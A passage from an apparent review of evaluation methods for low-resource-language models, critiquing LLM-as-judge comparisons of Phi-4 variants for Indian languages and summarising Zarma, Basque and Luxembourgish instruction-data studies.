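Chitale and colleagues also collected questions about Indian life and culture, because benchmarks don't show whether a model answers everyday questions well. GPT-4o compared the answers of seven versions of Phi-4, two at a time, and gave 91,982 verdicts. The version trained on UPDESH with shorter examples had the highest win rate, 71%, compared with 67% for the version trained on IndicAlign. No person rated the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that human ratings would have been a finer measure.

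The same team had already concluded that GPT-4o was a poor judge of fluency in these languages, and had warned against relying on such judges for cultural nuance. If GPT-4o favors a style of answer that native speakers find stiff, it will also favor a model trained on data in that style.

Collecting more verdicts would not reduce a shared bias. Each version took part in about 26,000 comparisons, so the sampling error on a win rate is only about half a percentage point. But that figure reflects only how precisely the study measured GPT-4o's preferences.

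GPT-4o's verdicts also conflict with the benchmarks. The Phi-4 trained only on translated data scored 1.8 out of 100 on generation, but GPT-4o still preferred it in 46% of its comparisons. The Aya version did reasonably well on generation but won only 9%. Perhaps the benchmarks gave low scores to answers in the wrong format, or GPT-4o overlooked bad writing. A few hundred comparisons by native speakers could have helped show which explanation was right.

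Automatic scores can be circular even when no judge is involved. Keita and colleagues report a BLEU score of 22.8 for their Zarma model and 13.5 for the machine-translation one, measured against answers held back from their own generated dataset. A model that had learned the generator's mistakes would do well on that test. The native speakers' preferences are much better evidence, even though the prompts came from the same dataset.

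*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) used benchmarks and human evaluation to compare ways of training a Basque model. Combining Basque and English instruction data gave consistent results on both kinds of evaluation, and models that had never trained on plain Basque text did worse whatever else the team tried.

Trained models can also be tested on exams written for people. In *LuxIT*, Valline, Lothritz and colleagues (2025) generated instruction data in Luxembourgish and filtered it with GPT-5 mini, which accepted 92.6% of the drafts. Three native speakers who read a sample of 100 would have accepted only 69%, though they often disagreed with each other. The team trained 14 small models on the accepted data and tested them on 629 questions from official language exams.

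Twelve of the 14 models improved on the exams, and the average gain was 5.4 percentage points, so data with many flaws can still teach a model something. Two of the smallest models got much worse, one by 22 points. Gains on the exams also didn't predict gains on other Luxembourgish tasks, where only nine models improved. Valline and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on the rejected drafts or on a random sample, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 mini's filtering made the data more useful.
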